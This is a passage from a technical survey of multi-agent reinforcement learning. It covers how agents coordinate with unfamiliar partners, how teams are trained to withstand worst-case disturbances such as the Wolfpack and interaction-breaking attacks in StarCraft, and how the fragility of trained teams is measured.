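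The most common remedy is to train an agent with a population of partners. Fictitious co-play trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at several stages, so the population includes both clumsy and skilled partners. A new agent then learns to work with all of them. CoMeDi trains partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, which pushes them towards different conventions. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on partners' behaviour and draws new partners from it, and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training to such a model. All of these methods rely on the future partner resembling one member of the population or a blend of several.

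Cross-environment cooperation keeps self-play but changes the kitchen in every episode. A habit such as always walking clockwise is of little use when the layout changes, so the agent has to learn more general ways of sharing the work. However, conventions depend only partly on the layout. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested the method on a task much like a two-lever game, in which two agents earn a reward only if both walk to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with varied goal positions coped with new positions, but their scores dropped with new partners because each training run had still formed its own convention.

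Zhang and colleagues therefore combine varied partners with varied environments. They first train six self-play agents across many kitchens and save copies of each from early, middle and late in training. They then train another agent with these saved partners, again across many kitchens, while it also learns to predict the next state of the game. To predict that state well, the agent must anticipate what its partner will do. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, agents trained this way earned about twice as much reward as agents trained with varied environments alone.

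The gain does not seem to come from an unusually varied population. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners' choices differed in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. Their population averaged 0.30 across the standard kitchens, about the same as fictitious co-play's 0.31 and well below CoMeDi's 0.43. The predictions do matter, since cross-play scores fell when the researchers removed them.

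State blocking creates varied partners without changing the kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) penalises a partner for getting close to a chosen state of the game, so that it has to find another way to do the job. The partner might, for example, carry onions round the other side of the counter. The agent that will be deployed practises half the time with such partners and half with copies of itself, without being told which state is blocked. The training program gradually avoids blocking states that the task requires, such as picking up a plate. The method assumes that an unfamiliar partner's habits will resemble sensible variations on good play.

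The table shows average returns from Kang and colleagues' experiments. In the four-goal task, four agents start at the centre of a grid and must each cover a different goal, which they can do in 24 ways. The other columns show returns in Overcooked kitchens.

| Training method | Four goals, self-play | Four goals, cross-play | Counter Circuit, self-play | Counter Circuit, cross-play | Forced Coordination, self-play | Forced Coordination, cross-play |
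|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 990 | 77 | 158 | 32 | 200 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 | 103 | 107 | 128 | 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 960 | 128 | 87 | 83 | 38 | 43 |
| Varied kitchens | – | – | 82 | 52 | 112 | 81 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 246 | 168 | 193 | 160 |

With four goals, the population methods hardly help. Their partners vary, but apparently not enough to cover the 24 ways of sharing out the goals. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 when Kang and colleagues removed the partners with blocked states, so these partners account for most of the benefit. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength separately for each kitchen, which probably inflates the method's scores a little.

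The gap between self-play and cross-play is not enough to judge these methods. The maximum-entropy population, which rewards partners for behaving differently from one another, has almost no gap in Forced Coordination, but only because it performs badly in both.

### What the old kitchens measured

Two agents can get a low cross-play score even when their conventions are compatible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a guessing game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, then presses any button she likes. Each button has its own pair of bulbs, and lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He and Alice don't need to agree on a button, because odd or even always gives the answer. Bobs trained by self-play still fail with new Alices, because the new Alices prefer buttons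 that light bulbs these Bobs rarely saw in training. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every Alice.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind. They let separately trained agents play together and saved every tenth state. They then continued training each agent with copies of itself, but started its episodes from the saved states. They repeated this process ten times. Different agents never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions, but each became familiar with the situations that arise with unfamiliar partners.

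In two of the five standard kitchens, plain self-play agents already worked well with partners they had not trained with. In Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. In Counter Circuit it shrank from 104 to 44, and in Coordination Ring from 118 to 71. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states explains most of the failures and that the old Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That is convincing for Forced Coordination, but Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring still had gaps of about a quarter of the self-play score. Some of the difficulty there may come from agents learning incompatible ways of dividing the work.

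Many of the methods that do well in these kitchens may therefore succeed by making agents less easily confused, without teaching them to work out a partner's convention. Being less easily confused is still useful, since it could keep a rescue robot from freezing when a teammate puts down a tool in an unusual place. But it would not help with the two radio pulses, where a robot has to discover what its partner means.

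OvercookedV2 adds kitchens that test this. Agents see only part of the room. The recipe changes, and it may be visible to only one cook, who has to communicate it to the other. In some kitchens no fixed policy can succeed with strangers, so the partners have to work out a code as they play. Other-Play helped in some kitchens, but all the methods that Gessler and colleagues tried struggled with many of the new ones, especially those that require a new code.

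Limited vision also means that the partner is often out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent to keep estimating where its unseen partner is and what it will do next. They tested the agent with 12 artificial partners it had not met, in a cooking game where each agent sees a seven-by-seven window of squares. It scored 249 in an open kitchen, against 166 for the next best method, and 126 against 77 in a ring-shaped one. There was no real difference in a version of Forced Coordination, where it scored 25 against 24.

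### Giving up some return for safety

The methods described so far try to keep a high score and extend it to new partners. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, accept a lower score so that their agents depend less on the partner. The agents are risk-averse, so they give extra weight to the partner's less helpful actions. This is milder than training against the worst case.

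Stag Hunt, a classic coordination game, shows the effect. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. If the partner chooses the stag nine times in ten, the stag is worth 3.6 on average and looks clearly better than the hare. A risk-averse agent can replace the average with

$$V=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa u}\big],$$

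where $u$ is the payoff and a larger $\kappa$ means more aversion to risk. With $\kappa=2$, the stag's value drops to about 1.15, below the certain 2, so the agent hunts hares.

In a grid version of the stag hunt, pairs with little aversion to risk learned to hunt stags and got a team return near 60, while the most cautious pairs hunted hares and got about 20. Gonzales and colleagues then made the partner repeat one fixed action some of the time. The stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters' hardly changed. Hunting stags still gives the higher return unless that return falls by more than about two-thirds.

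The trade-off was better in Overcooked. Moderate risk aversion reduced performance only slightly in self-play, and these agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their return when the partner repeated a fixed action 30 per cent of the time. Agents with little or no risk aversion kept less than 40 per cent. With unseen artificial partners, the moderately risk-averse agent earned two to three times as much as its partner, but this comparison does not show how much the pair achieved together. Gonzales and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

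### From artificial partners to people

Three trials from 2026 compare how methods perform with artificial partners and with people. In Kang and colleagues' trial, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. Scores were generally lower with people than between artificial agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in the participants' experience of the game.

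Zhang and colleagues had 73 people each play one 200-step game with an agent from each of six methods, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The agent trained with both varied partners and varied kitchens earned the highest average return. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less. It achieved these results even though it had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the five other methods had trained in the one being played. Its running estimate of a person's skill loosely matched how much experience that person reported.

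In Yang and colleagues' trial, 66 people each played the limited-vision game with three of the methods. The agent that estimates its partner's position again earned the most, and more people ranked it first than either of the others.

Each trial therefore had the same winner with people as with artificial partners. This is encouraging, but the winner was always the method the researchers had just invented, and agreement about first place does not show that cross-play would rank the other methods correctly. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) observe in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play predicts results with people.

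In Hanabi, off-belief agents did well in cross-play and with a program that imitated human players, but one did worse than a much simpler program when paired with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a contest in which 21 people played with seven agents. The winner, which weighed up 12 features of the game, averaged 16.5 points, about four more than the off-belief agent. Kantack had fitted one version of the winning program to 376 of his own decisions, of which it reproduced 64 per cent, and then trained another version to play well with the first. The resulting agent had learned some human habits, such as pointing out a single card when it is safe to play.

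Other-Play had earlier averaged 15.8 with members of a board game club, and pairs of people on a Hanabi website average about 17. These figures come from different groups of players, so they allow only a rough comparison of the agents.

Testing agents with programs that imitate people is cheaper than running a trial with people, but it cannot fully replace one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the imitations commonly used in Overcooked with recorded games of real players, and found that the players divided the cooking and deliveries between the two cooks in ways the imitations never did.

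Simmons and colleagues try to make artificial partners more human by giving them human limits. These agents react late, miss small changes and cannot press buttons too quickly. In the task, different players control the main engine and side thrusters of a spacecraft they must land together. In a pilot with 20 people flying alone, the participants pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times a second on average, compared with 1.6 times for the limited agents and 6.1 times for ordinary agents.

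Agents trained with the limited partners did no better than agents from two population methods when all of them were paired with a new kind of partner. Every agent, whatever its training, scored lowest with the limited partners. If people resemble these partners, cross-play between ordinary agents overestimates how well the agents will do with a person. Simmons and colleagues have planned a trial in which 100 people will fly with four types of agent, to compare the resulting ranking of agents with the one from cross-play.

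## Training against worst-case disturbances

The risk-averse agents in the stag hunt gave extra weight to a partner's unhelpful actions. Robust training usually goes further and prepares a team for the worst disturbance that its designers think possible. In its standard form, it looks for the joint policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;J(\pi,u)$$

where $J(\pi,u)$ is the expected return of the joint policy $\pi$ under the perturbation $u$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of perturbations that the designers want to cover. Researchers call this a max-min objective. The robustness score defined earlier averages over such a set, whereas here only the worst member counts.

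Suppose one search plan scores 100 in clear air, 80 in smoke and 20 when the radios fail, and a more cautious plan scores 70, 65 and 60. If the set contains only clear air and smoke, the first plan is better, because its worst score is 80 and the cautious plan's is 65. Adding radio failure reverses the choice, because the worst scores become 20 and 60. If the designers also add a total collapse of the building, in which both plans score 0, the worst scores are equal and the objective no longer favors either plan. Designers can therefore make the set too small to cover real dangers, or so large that the team prepares for situations in which nothing it does will help.

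The kinds of disturbance the set allows also matter. A set that allows slight noise in every camera covers dust, but not a robot that walks off in the wrong direction. Letting one robot do anything would cover that failure, but not small errors in four cameras at once.

Finding the worst case takes a lot of computation because disturbances to several agents combine. On the StarCraft map 8m, eight agents have up to 14 actions each. A disturber that changes four agents' actions can choose the four in 70 ways and switch each one to any of up to 13 wrong actions, which gives up to about two million options per step. The options multiply from step to step, and the worst one may change whenever the team learns something. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* that finding the worst disturber of a fixed team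 is itself a reinforcement learning problem. An exact method would have to solve that problem again after every update, so practical methods approximate the solution.

### Learned disturbers

One approximation replaces the minimum with a program that disturbs the team during training. Many earlier programs of this kind attacked one agent at a time, and the other agents learned to cover for it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built one that also attacks the agents that come to help. It works in four steps:

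1. A neural network predicts how the next 20 steps will unfold. The disturber is more likely to strike when it expects the largest loss of team value.
2. It picks one agent at random and replaces that agent's action with the one that gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$, the team value in QMIX.
3. It calculates how this loss would change the other agents' own values in one training update. The agents whose preferences would shift most are the likely helpers.
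4. For the next three steps, it forces the helpers to take low-value actions as well.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained QMIX teams under the Wolfpack attack and called the method WALL. Across six StarCraft maps, ordinary QMIX teams won 98.7 per cent of undisturbed games, 78.6 per cent with random wrong actions and 39.4 per cent under Wolfpack. WALL teams won 99.4, 95.9 and 93.4 per cent under the same conditions. In the replays, WALL agents that were not under attack moved to protect those that were.

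Teams became more robust when they trained against a version of Wolfpack that chose its first victim at random than against the more damaging version, which chose the agent whose loss would hurt the team most. Lee, Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of attacks under random choice.

A second disturber, from the same laboratory, targets the connections between agents. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split the team at random into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, at the start of each episode. They measure the influence of $G_2$ on $G_1$ by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Given the team's history so far, this influence has two parts:

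$$I(o^{G_1}_{t+1},a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t)=I(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\,a^{G_2}_t\mid a^{G_1}_t)+I(a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t)$$

The first part is how much the actions of $G_2$ affect what $G_1$ observes next. To reduce it, the disturber blanks out the inputs that carry the most information about the other group, so the two groups can hardly see each other. The second part is how closely the groups' actions are related. To reduce it, the disturber sometimes replaces the actions of $G_1$ with those least related to the actions of $G_2$. In StarCraft, this often makes units retreat from their teammates. The disturber may intervene more often once the team is winning 80 per cent of its games.

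On 8m, ordinary QMIX teams won 7.3 per cent of games under this attack, while teams trained against it with a method called IBAL won 88.4 per cent. IBAL also helped when a unit was missing from the start, which bears on a question that Lin and colleagues' experiment with the Stalker left open. When teams began one unit short on 2s3z, the map used in that experiment, ordinary QMIX teams won no games and IBAL teams won 81.7 per cent. Four units can therefore usually beat five, so most of the ordinary teams' failure came from how they had learned to play rather than from the loss of strength.

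### Beliefs about which teammate is faulty

A team could also work out who is faulty and adapt. Engineers call a fault Byzantine when an agent may do anything at all and the others don't know which agent it is. Li, Guo and colleagues have each agent keep a belief about this and choose its policy by

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}}V_{\theta}(s)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ states which agent is faulty, if any, $H$ is what the agent has observed and done so far, $\hat{\pi}$ is the faulty agent's policy and $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected return from the state $s$. The minimum makes each possible fault as harmful as it can be, and the average weights the faults by how likely they now seem. Simpler methods use the odds from before the episode and never update them.

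The beam example from earlier shows the benefit. Half of the training episodes have no faulty agent and the rest have one, chosen at random, so each of the four robots has a 12.5 per cent chance of being faulty. Suppose a working robot misses one lift in 50 and a faulty one never lifts. After robot 3 misses a single lift, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is faulty to 88 per cent. The chance that it will lift next time is then about 12 per cent. Its partner should lift only if that chance is above 25 per cent, so it should wait or fetch robot 4. If robot 3 lifts later, the probability that it is faulty falls to zero.

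Real agents do not have such exact probabilities, so each one uses a neural network to estimate the belief from its own history. The network learns to do this during training, when the program has access to the faulty agent's identity.

To test the method, Li, Guo and colleagues froze the trained team, then trained a new attacker to control each agent in turn. They ran this test in a game of four StarCraft units against three, in level-based foraging and in a two-agent matching game. With one member working against them, the teams came close to the highest reward possible and did about as well as teams that were told who was faulty. Over a wider range of faults, including random actions and noisy observations, their average reward was 25.45 per cent above the baselines in StarCraft, 5.88 per cent in foraging and 5.81 per cent in the matching game. One of the baselines, ordinary MAPPO, did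 no better than their method when every agent worked properly.

In one StarCraft replay of a team without beliefs, the attacker's unit advanced as if to help. Two damaged teammates fell back, apparently counting on its support, and left a third, weaker unit to be destroyed.

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that the belief converges to the truth over time, and that the team then does at least as well against the worst fault as a team that never updates. The proof assumes exact Bayesian updating, and the model allows only one faulty agent, which stays the same throughout an episode. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so a rescue may be over before the robots have gathered enough evidence.

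### Smooth policies

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, start from a simpler idea: a small change in what an agent observes should cause only a small change in what it does. Their method, ERNIE, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L(w)$ of a network with weights $w$:

$$\min_{w}\;L(w)+\lambda\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(\pi_i(o_i+\delta),\,\pi_i(o_i)\big)\Big]$$

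For each observation $o_i$, the program searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most alters the policy's output. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this difference, which is measured by $D$ and weighted by $\lambda$. Alternating between the search and the adjustment made training unstable, so each adjustment also accounts for how the worst $\delta$ will shift in response.

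Another version guards against wrong actions by penalising large changes in the team's value when a few agents act differently. It searches for the most harmful change one agent at a time. For four agents on 8m, this would take about 450 evaluations per step instead of two million, but it can miss changes that are harmful only in combination. In the experiments, changing a single agent's action was enough to improve robustness.

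ERNIE has a mathematical guarantee. If the total change in a policy's action probabilities is at most $L_\pi$ times the change in its input, then noise of size $\epsilon$ or less changes the expected return by at most

$$\frac{2L_{\pi}\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

when each reward lies between −1 and 1. This holds for any environment, but it is a weak promise in long tasks. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, the noise must not shift the action probabilities by more than 0.0005 in total at any step. Few useful policies are that smooth, because a robot at the edge of a stairwell has to change its action abruptly.

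ERNIE did better in tests than this bound suggests. Bukharin and colleagues trained traffic lights at four junctions, then changed the cars' speed, the amount of traffic, the road layout or the sensor noise. ERNIE kept rewards steadier than ordinary training. Training with random noise helped against random noise but did poorly when the cars' speed was changed. The best runs were equally good with every method, so ERNIE's benefit came from its weaker runs. ERNIE was less effective against coordinated attacks such as Wolfpack, under which ERNIE teams won 50.5 per cent of games in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' tests, only 11 percentage points more than ordinary QMIX teams.

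### One worst case for the whole team

Disturbances can also come from the environment itself, when the building differs from the simulator. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, define the value of a joint action as its value in the worst of a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible environments:

$$Q^{\mathcal{P}}_{tot}(h,a)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}Q^{P}_{tot}(h,a)$$

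Here $h$ is the team's joint history and $a$ its joint action. This value is hard to split between agents that act separately. Letting each agent prepare for its own worst case, the obvious approach, can lead the team to the wrong action. Qu, Yeh and colleagues prove this with a small example, recast here as two robots that each choose the left or right corridor in a building that may be A or B.

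| Robot 1, robot 2 | Team value in A | Team value in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Left, right | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Right, left | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right, right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The safest plan is for both robots to take the same corridor. Each team value is the sum of the two robots' own values. For robot 1, going left is worth 0 in building A and 0.2 in building B, and going right is worth 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B. Its worst cases are therefore 0 for left and 0.1 for right, so it goes right. Robot 2's worst cases are 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, so it goes left. Together, these choices guarantee only 0.6, because each robot compared one corridor's value in one building with the other corridor's value in the other building.

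The remedy is to take every agent's values from the same environment, the one that is worst for the team as a whole when it takes its best robust joint action. Qu, Yeh and colleagues prove that the agents' separate choices then match that joint action. This works with value decomposition networks (VDN), QMIX and a related method, QTRAN.

A number $\rho$ sets how far the possible environments may differ from the simulator. In one version, each step may lead to any outcome at all with probability $\rho$, including a failed state worth nothing. The team's value for an action then moves towards

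$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q_{tot}(h',a')\big]$$

where $h'$ and $a'$ are the next history and joint action. This is ordinary training with a lower discount factor, which helps to explain why a large $\rho$ makes a team too cautious. With $\gamma$ still at 0.99, the survivor found at step 50 adds 3.7 points instead of 6 when $\rho$ is 0.01, and only 0.03 when $\rho$ is 0.1. A second version, total variation, allows a limited amount of probability to shift towards the worst outcomes.

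Qu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated heating and cooling in buildings. The table gives normalised returns for ordinary training and for the total-variation version.

| Method | New season, ordinary | New season, robust | New climate and season, ordinary | New climate and season, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.440 | 0.627 |
| QMIX | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.478 | 0.520 |
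| QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.861 | 0.654 | 0.733 |

The gains are mostly larger under the bigger change, although QMIX's gain under that change is no larger than the uncertainty in the averages. In StarCraft with noise added to the enemies' positions, a small $\rho$ raised the win rate, but a larger one lowered it again.

If the real environment belongs to the set, the robust value of a joint action is guaranteed never to exceed its true value there, so an operator could read it as a cautious estimate. But nobody can check in advance that a collapsed building belongs to the set. The proof also assumes that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, which smoke would prevent, and a trained network only approximates the robust value.

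### Whether robustness costs ordinary performance

Under ordinary conditions, a perfect solution to the max-min objective can at most match the policy that is best for those conditions. Yet Qu and colleagues report several cases in which robust training improved performance in the same environment where the agents had trained. In those cases, ordinary training must have missed the best policy. They attribute the improvement to robust training reducing the errors that arise when agents have partial information and act separately.

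IBAL produced similar gains on SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft challenge that varies the units and starting positions from game to game. Without any attack, the win rate in its three scenarios rose from 60.9 per cent with ordinary QMIX to 78.1 per cent with IBAL, from 45.3 to 51.6 per cent, and from 54.7 to 77.2 per cent. QMIX had left plenty of room for improvement, and practice with disrupted teamwork probably helped in games that were already unpredictable. In a foraging task with ten agents, QMIX already succeeded 97 per cent of the time, and IBAL succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

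Other methods do reduce performance in undisturbed games. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that teams trained with RARL, an older method whose attacker keeps adapting to the team, won 92.5 per cent of these games, compared with 98.7 per cent for ordinary QMIX. On one map, RARL averaged 84.0 per cent over five runs with a standard deviation of 33.7, which is about what four runs at 99 per cent and one at 24 would give. The lower average there seems to come from occasional training failures rather than slightly overcautious play. Li, Guo and colleagues found that M3DDPG, which trains each agent as if all its teammates might work against it, could not learn cooperative tasks when they allowed large disturbances.

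Caution can also lower performance. Qu, Yeh and colleagues tested GroupDR, an existing method that prepares for the worst of several training environments. Combined with VDN, it scored 0.624 both in the new season and in the new climate and season. This was 0.25 below ordinary training in the new season, the milder change, and 0.18 above it when the climate changed too. The stag hunt involves the same trade-off, since hunting hares is safer but earns less. Better training can remove losses caused by unstable learning, but agents that choose the safer option will still give up the larger reward.

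### Why a defence may fail against a different disturbance

Lee, Kang and colleagues tested teams under attacks that the teams had not trained against. The table gives the percentage of games won on the 8m map. Targeted noise is a small change to one agent's observation that lowers the estimated value of its action.

| Training | No disturbance | Targeted noise | Wolfpack | Interaction breaking | One unit missing |
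|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 92.8 | 75.7 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Targeted noise | 98.0 | 96.5 | 41.7 | 10.4 | 21.9 |
| ERNIE | 96.9 | 90.7 | 26.7 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| WALL | 96.5 | 92.7 | 85.5 | 13.5 | 25.4 |
| IBAL | 99.3 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 |

In 2025, WALL had the highest average win rate against every attack in its paper. A year later, the new attack reduced WALL's win rate to 13.5 per cent on this map. WALL teams learn to protect a teammate in trouble, which probably stops working when the agents cannot see each other. IBAL did well in every column, but its developers also chose the tests, and a later attack may expose a weakness in it too.

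The theory behind WALL and IBAL does not rule this out. It shows that a team facing a fixed disturber is in effect solving another Dec-POMDP, with the disturber as part of the environment, so ordinary training methods still work. A different disturber creates a different problem, for which the theory provides no guarantees.

Some defences also work against disturbances they were not trained on. In Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments, a method designed for noisy observations failed when an agent took wrong actions, but the teams with beliefs about faulty teammates coped with noisy observations they had not seen in training. Noise does harm only by changing what an agent does, so a team that is ready for any action by one agent is also ready for any noise in that agent's sensors. This protection does not cover noise in several agents at once.

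## Measuring fragility before deployment

No defence covers every disturbance, so a rescue service needs to find out where its robots fail before it sends them into a building. A team's average return, the number researchers most often report, is a poor guide to where it will fail. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from work with single robots. Two policies for a simulated arm that opens a drawer both scored 99.6 per cent on the task, but the score left out the strain on the arm's joints. One policy kept the joints within their safety limit in 84 per cent of episodes, and the other in none.

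### Rare failures and lucky training runs

An average also hides rare but serious failures. If a team abandons a survivor worth 10 points in one mission out of a hundred, its average return falls by only 0.1, and a short test may not contain the failure at all. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) and found that 32 episodes per test was the most common choice. A test of 32 missions would have a 72 per cent chance of containing no abandoned survivor. With 320 missions, that chance falls to 4 per cent.

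Training also introduces chance, because every run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the network's initial weights and its random exploration. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce teams of very different quality, as probably happened with the RARL teams on one StarCraft map. Yet a third of the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed gave no proper estimate of uncertainty. Win rates for QMIX on the MMM2 map also varied widely between papers. Differences in game version and training length explained part of this, but win rates still varied among papers that used the same version and training length.

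The choice of maps can reverse a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues re-examined the original StarCraft results for four algorithms on 14 maps, where QMIX clearly beat VDN. When they kept only six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Six was a typical number of maps for a paper at the time.

The proposed remedy is a fixed protocol in which researchers train each algorithm ten times with different seeds, test it on 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps, and test the best policy on 320 episodes. They rescale the returns so that tasks are comparable, then pool the runs. The main score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. Its 95 per cent confidence interval comes from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs and measures how much the score varies. Researchers also publish their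 settings, code and raw results, and benchmark designers decide which maps everyone must use.

The protocol is better suited to comparing algorithms than to vetting a team. If a fifth of the runs score 24 and the rest score 99, the ordinary mean is 84 but the interquartile mean is 99, because the failed runs all fall in the lowest quarter, which it discards. The protocol also includes performance profiles, which reveal these failures by showing the share of runs that reach each score. But a rescue service deploys the team trained in a single run, so it has to test that team, however good the algorithm's typical result is.

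### Maps that a team can win blind

By 2021, the best algorithms won close to 100 per cent of games on most of the popular StarCraft maps. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found that teams could win on many of these maps without observing the battle. They trained "blind" teams, whose agents received only an identity number and the current time step, so they could learn a sequence of moves but could not react to anything. On four maps, including 2s3z, blind teams trained with MAPPO did as well as teams with normal observations. Blind training failed completely on only four of the benchmark's maps. A memorised sequence can work because each map always starts with the same units in much the same places, and the battle then unfolds in much the same way.

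This affects how to read some of the robustness results. Lin and colleagues, for example, attacked a Stalker's observations on 2s3z. A blind team would be immune to that attack because it uses no observations, but it would be helpless if the enemy started somewhere else. Blind training failed on corridor and 5m_vs_6m, the same maps where Hu, Yao and colleagues' teams lost the largest share of their wins when they ignored all messages. Those maps may just be harder. But a team that can win with memorised moves has little need of messages, so a test on an easy map can make lost communication look less harmful than it would be elsewhere.

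SMACv2 replaces the fixed scenarios with three changes:

- The game draws each team's unit types at random for every episode.
- Units start in random positions, either facing the enemy across the map or surrounded at its centre.
- Each type of unit has its true sight and attack range, where the old benchmark gave all types the same ones.

Blind teams could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Ordinary teams also struggled on some, and won very few games with 20 units against 23. An optional challenge addresses the complaint that StarCraft agents can observe nearly everything. In its hardest form, only the first unit to spot an enemy can ever see it, so the others have to infer where it is. Teams of six agents facing five enemies nearly solved some maps when every agent could see all enemies in range, but struggled to win even a modest share of games under this rule.

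SMACv2 tests only part of robustness. It draws its test games from the same distribution as its training games, so a team meets new arrangements of familiar units but no faulty sensors or teammates. The published comparison also used only three seeds per algorithm. Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks, since a research community can overfit to one.

### Thirteen perturbations and 18 tasks

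Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of trained teams under perturbation, in a study that separates robustness from resilience. They used 18 tasks in four simulated environments: six with a pair of robot hands, six with a swarm of quadrotors, three on traffic control and three on voltage control in a power network.

| Perturbation | Forms | Agents affected | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise; the change that most alters an agent's choice at that moment; changes by an attacker trained to do lasting damage | All agents slightly, or one agent strongly | 6 |
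| Actions | Random actions; the action that looks worst at that moment; actions by a trained attacker | All agents occasionally, or one agent often | 6 |
| Environment | Changes to properties such as speed or the size of obstacles, with the worst of 50 trials counted | All agents | 1 |

Li and colleagues tested each team 27 times: once without any perturbation, 13 times with a perturbation in force, and 13 times starting from the state where the perturbation had left the team. They also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of the network or how fast it learns. Changing these one at a time gave 34 versions. With five seeds and 18 tasks, that makes 3,060 combinations and 82,620 tests.

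Versions that cooperated better without any perturbation were usually also more robust and more resilient under mild perturbations, but the link weakened steadily as perturbations did more damage. Severity accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in how closely cooperation was linked to robustness, and about 58 per cent of the variation in how closely it was linked to resilience. Improving ordinary performance can therefore help a lot with minor problems such as a little dust on the lenses, but an engineer who expects a robot to lose control needs measures designed for that.

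Robustness to one category of perturbation poorly predicted robustness to another. Teams trained with MADDPG were more robust to wrong actions, while teams trained with MAPPO or HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles, were more robust to noisy observations. Li and colleagues attribute the first result to the noise that MADDPG adds to agents' actions throughout training, which gets the agents used to wrong actions.

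The evidence on individual defences is less consistent. Li and colleagues say that a defence against wrong actions can leave a team vulnerable to noise, and they cite the teams whose agents hold beliefs about faulty teammates as an example. In the original experiments, however, those teams coped with noise fairly well.

Li and colleagues also conclude that robustness to small disturbances of every agent does not carry over to a large disturbance of one agent. They point to M3DDPG, which prepares agents for the first kind of disturbance but fails under the second. Their statistics support this conclusion less firmly. The degrees of freedom imply that they compared 144 correlations, but the 12 types of perturbation form only 66 pairs, so the analysis seems to count each pair at least twice. If each pair were counted once, the difference in robustness would probably not be statistically significant.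 The differences between observation, action and environment perturbations are large enough to remain significant after the same correction.

Work on single agents supports the broader finding. Chen and colleagues evaluated robust training methods under 273 perturbation settings, using software that adds delays and changes in appearance to an earlier benchmark, Robust Gymnasium. Methods did not reliably do best against the type of disturbance they were designed for. On average, robust methods beat ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but by only 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for the task.

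### What tuning gained

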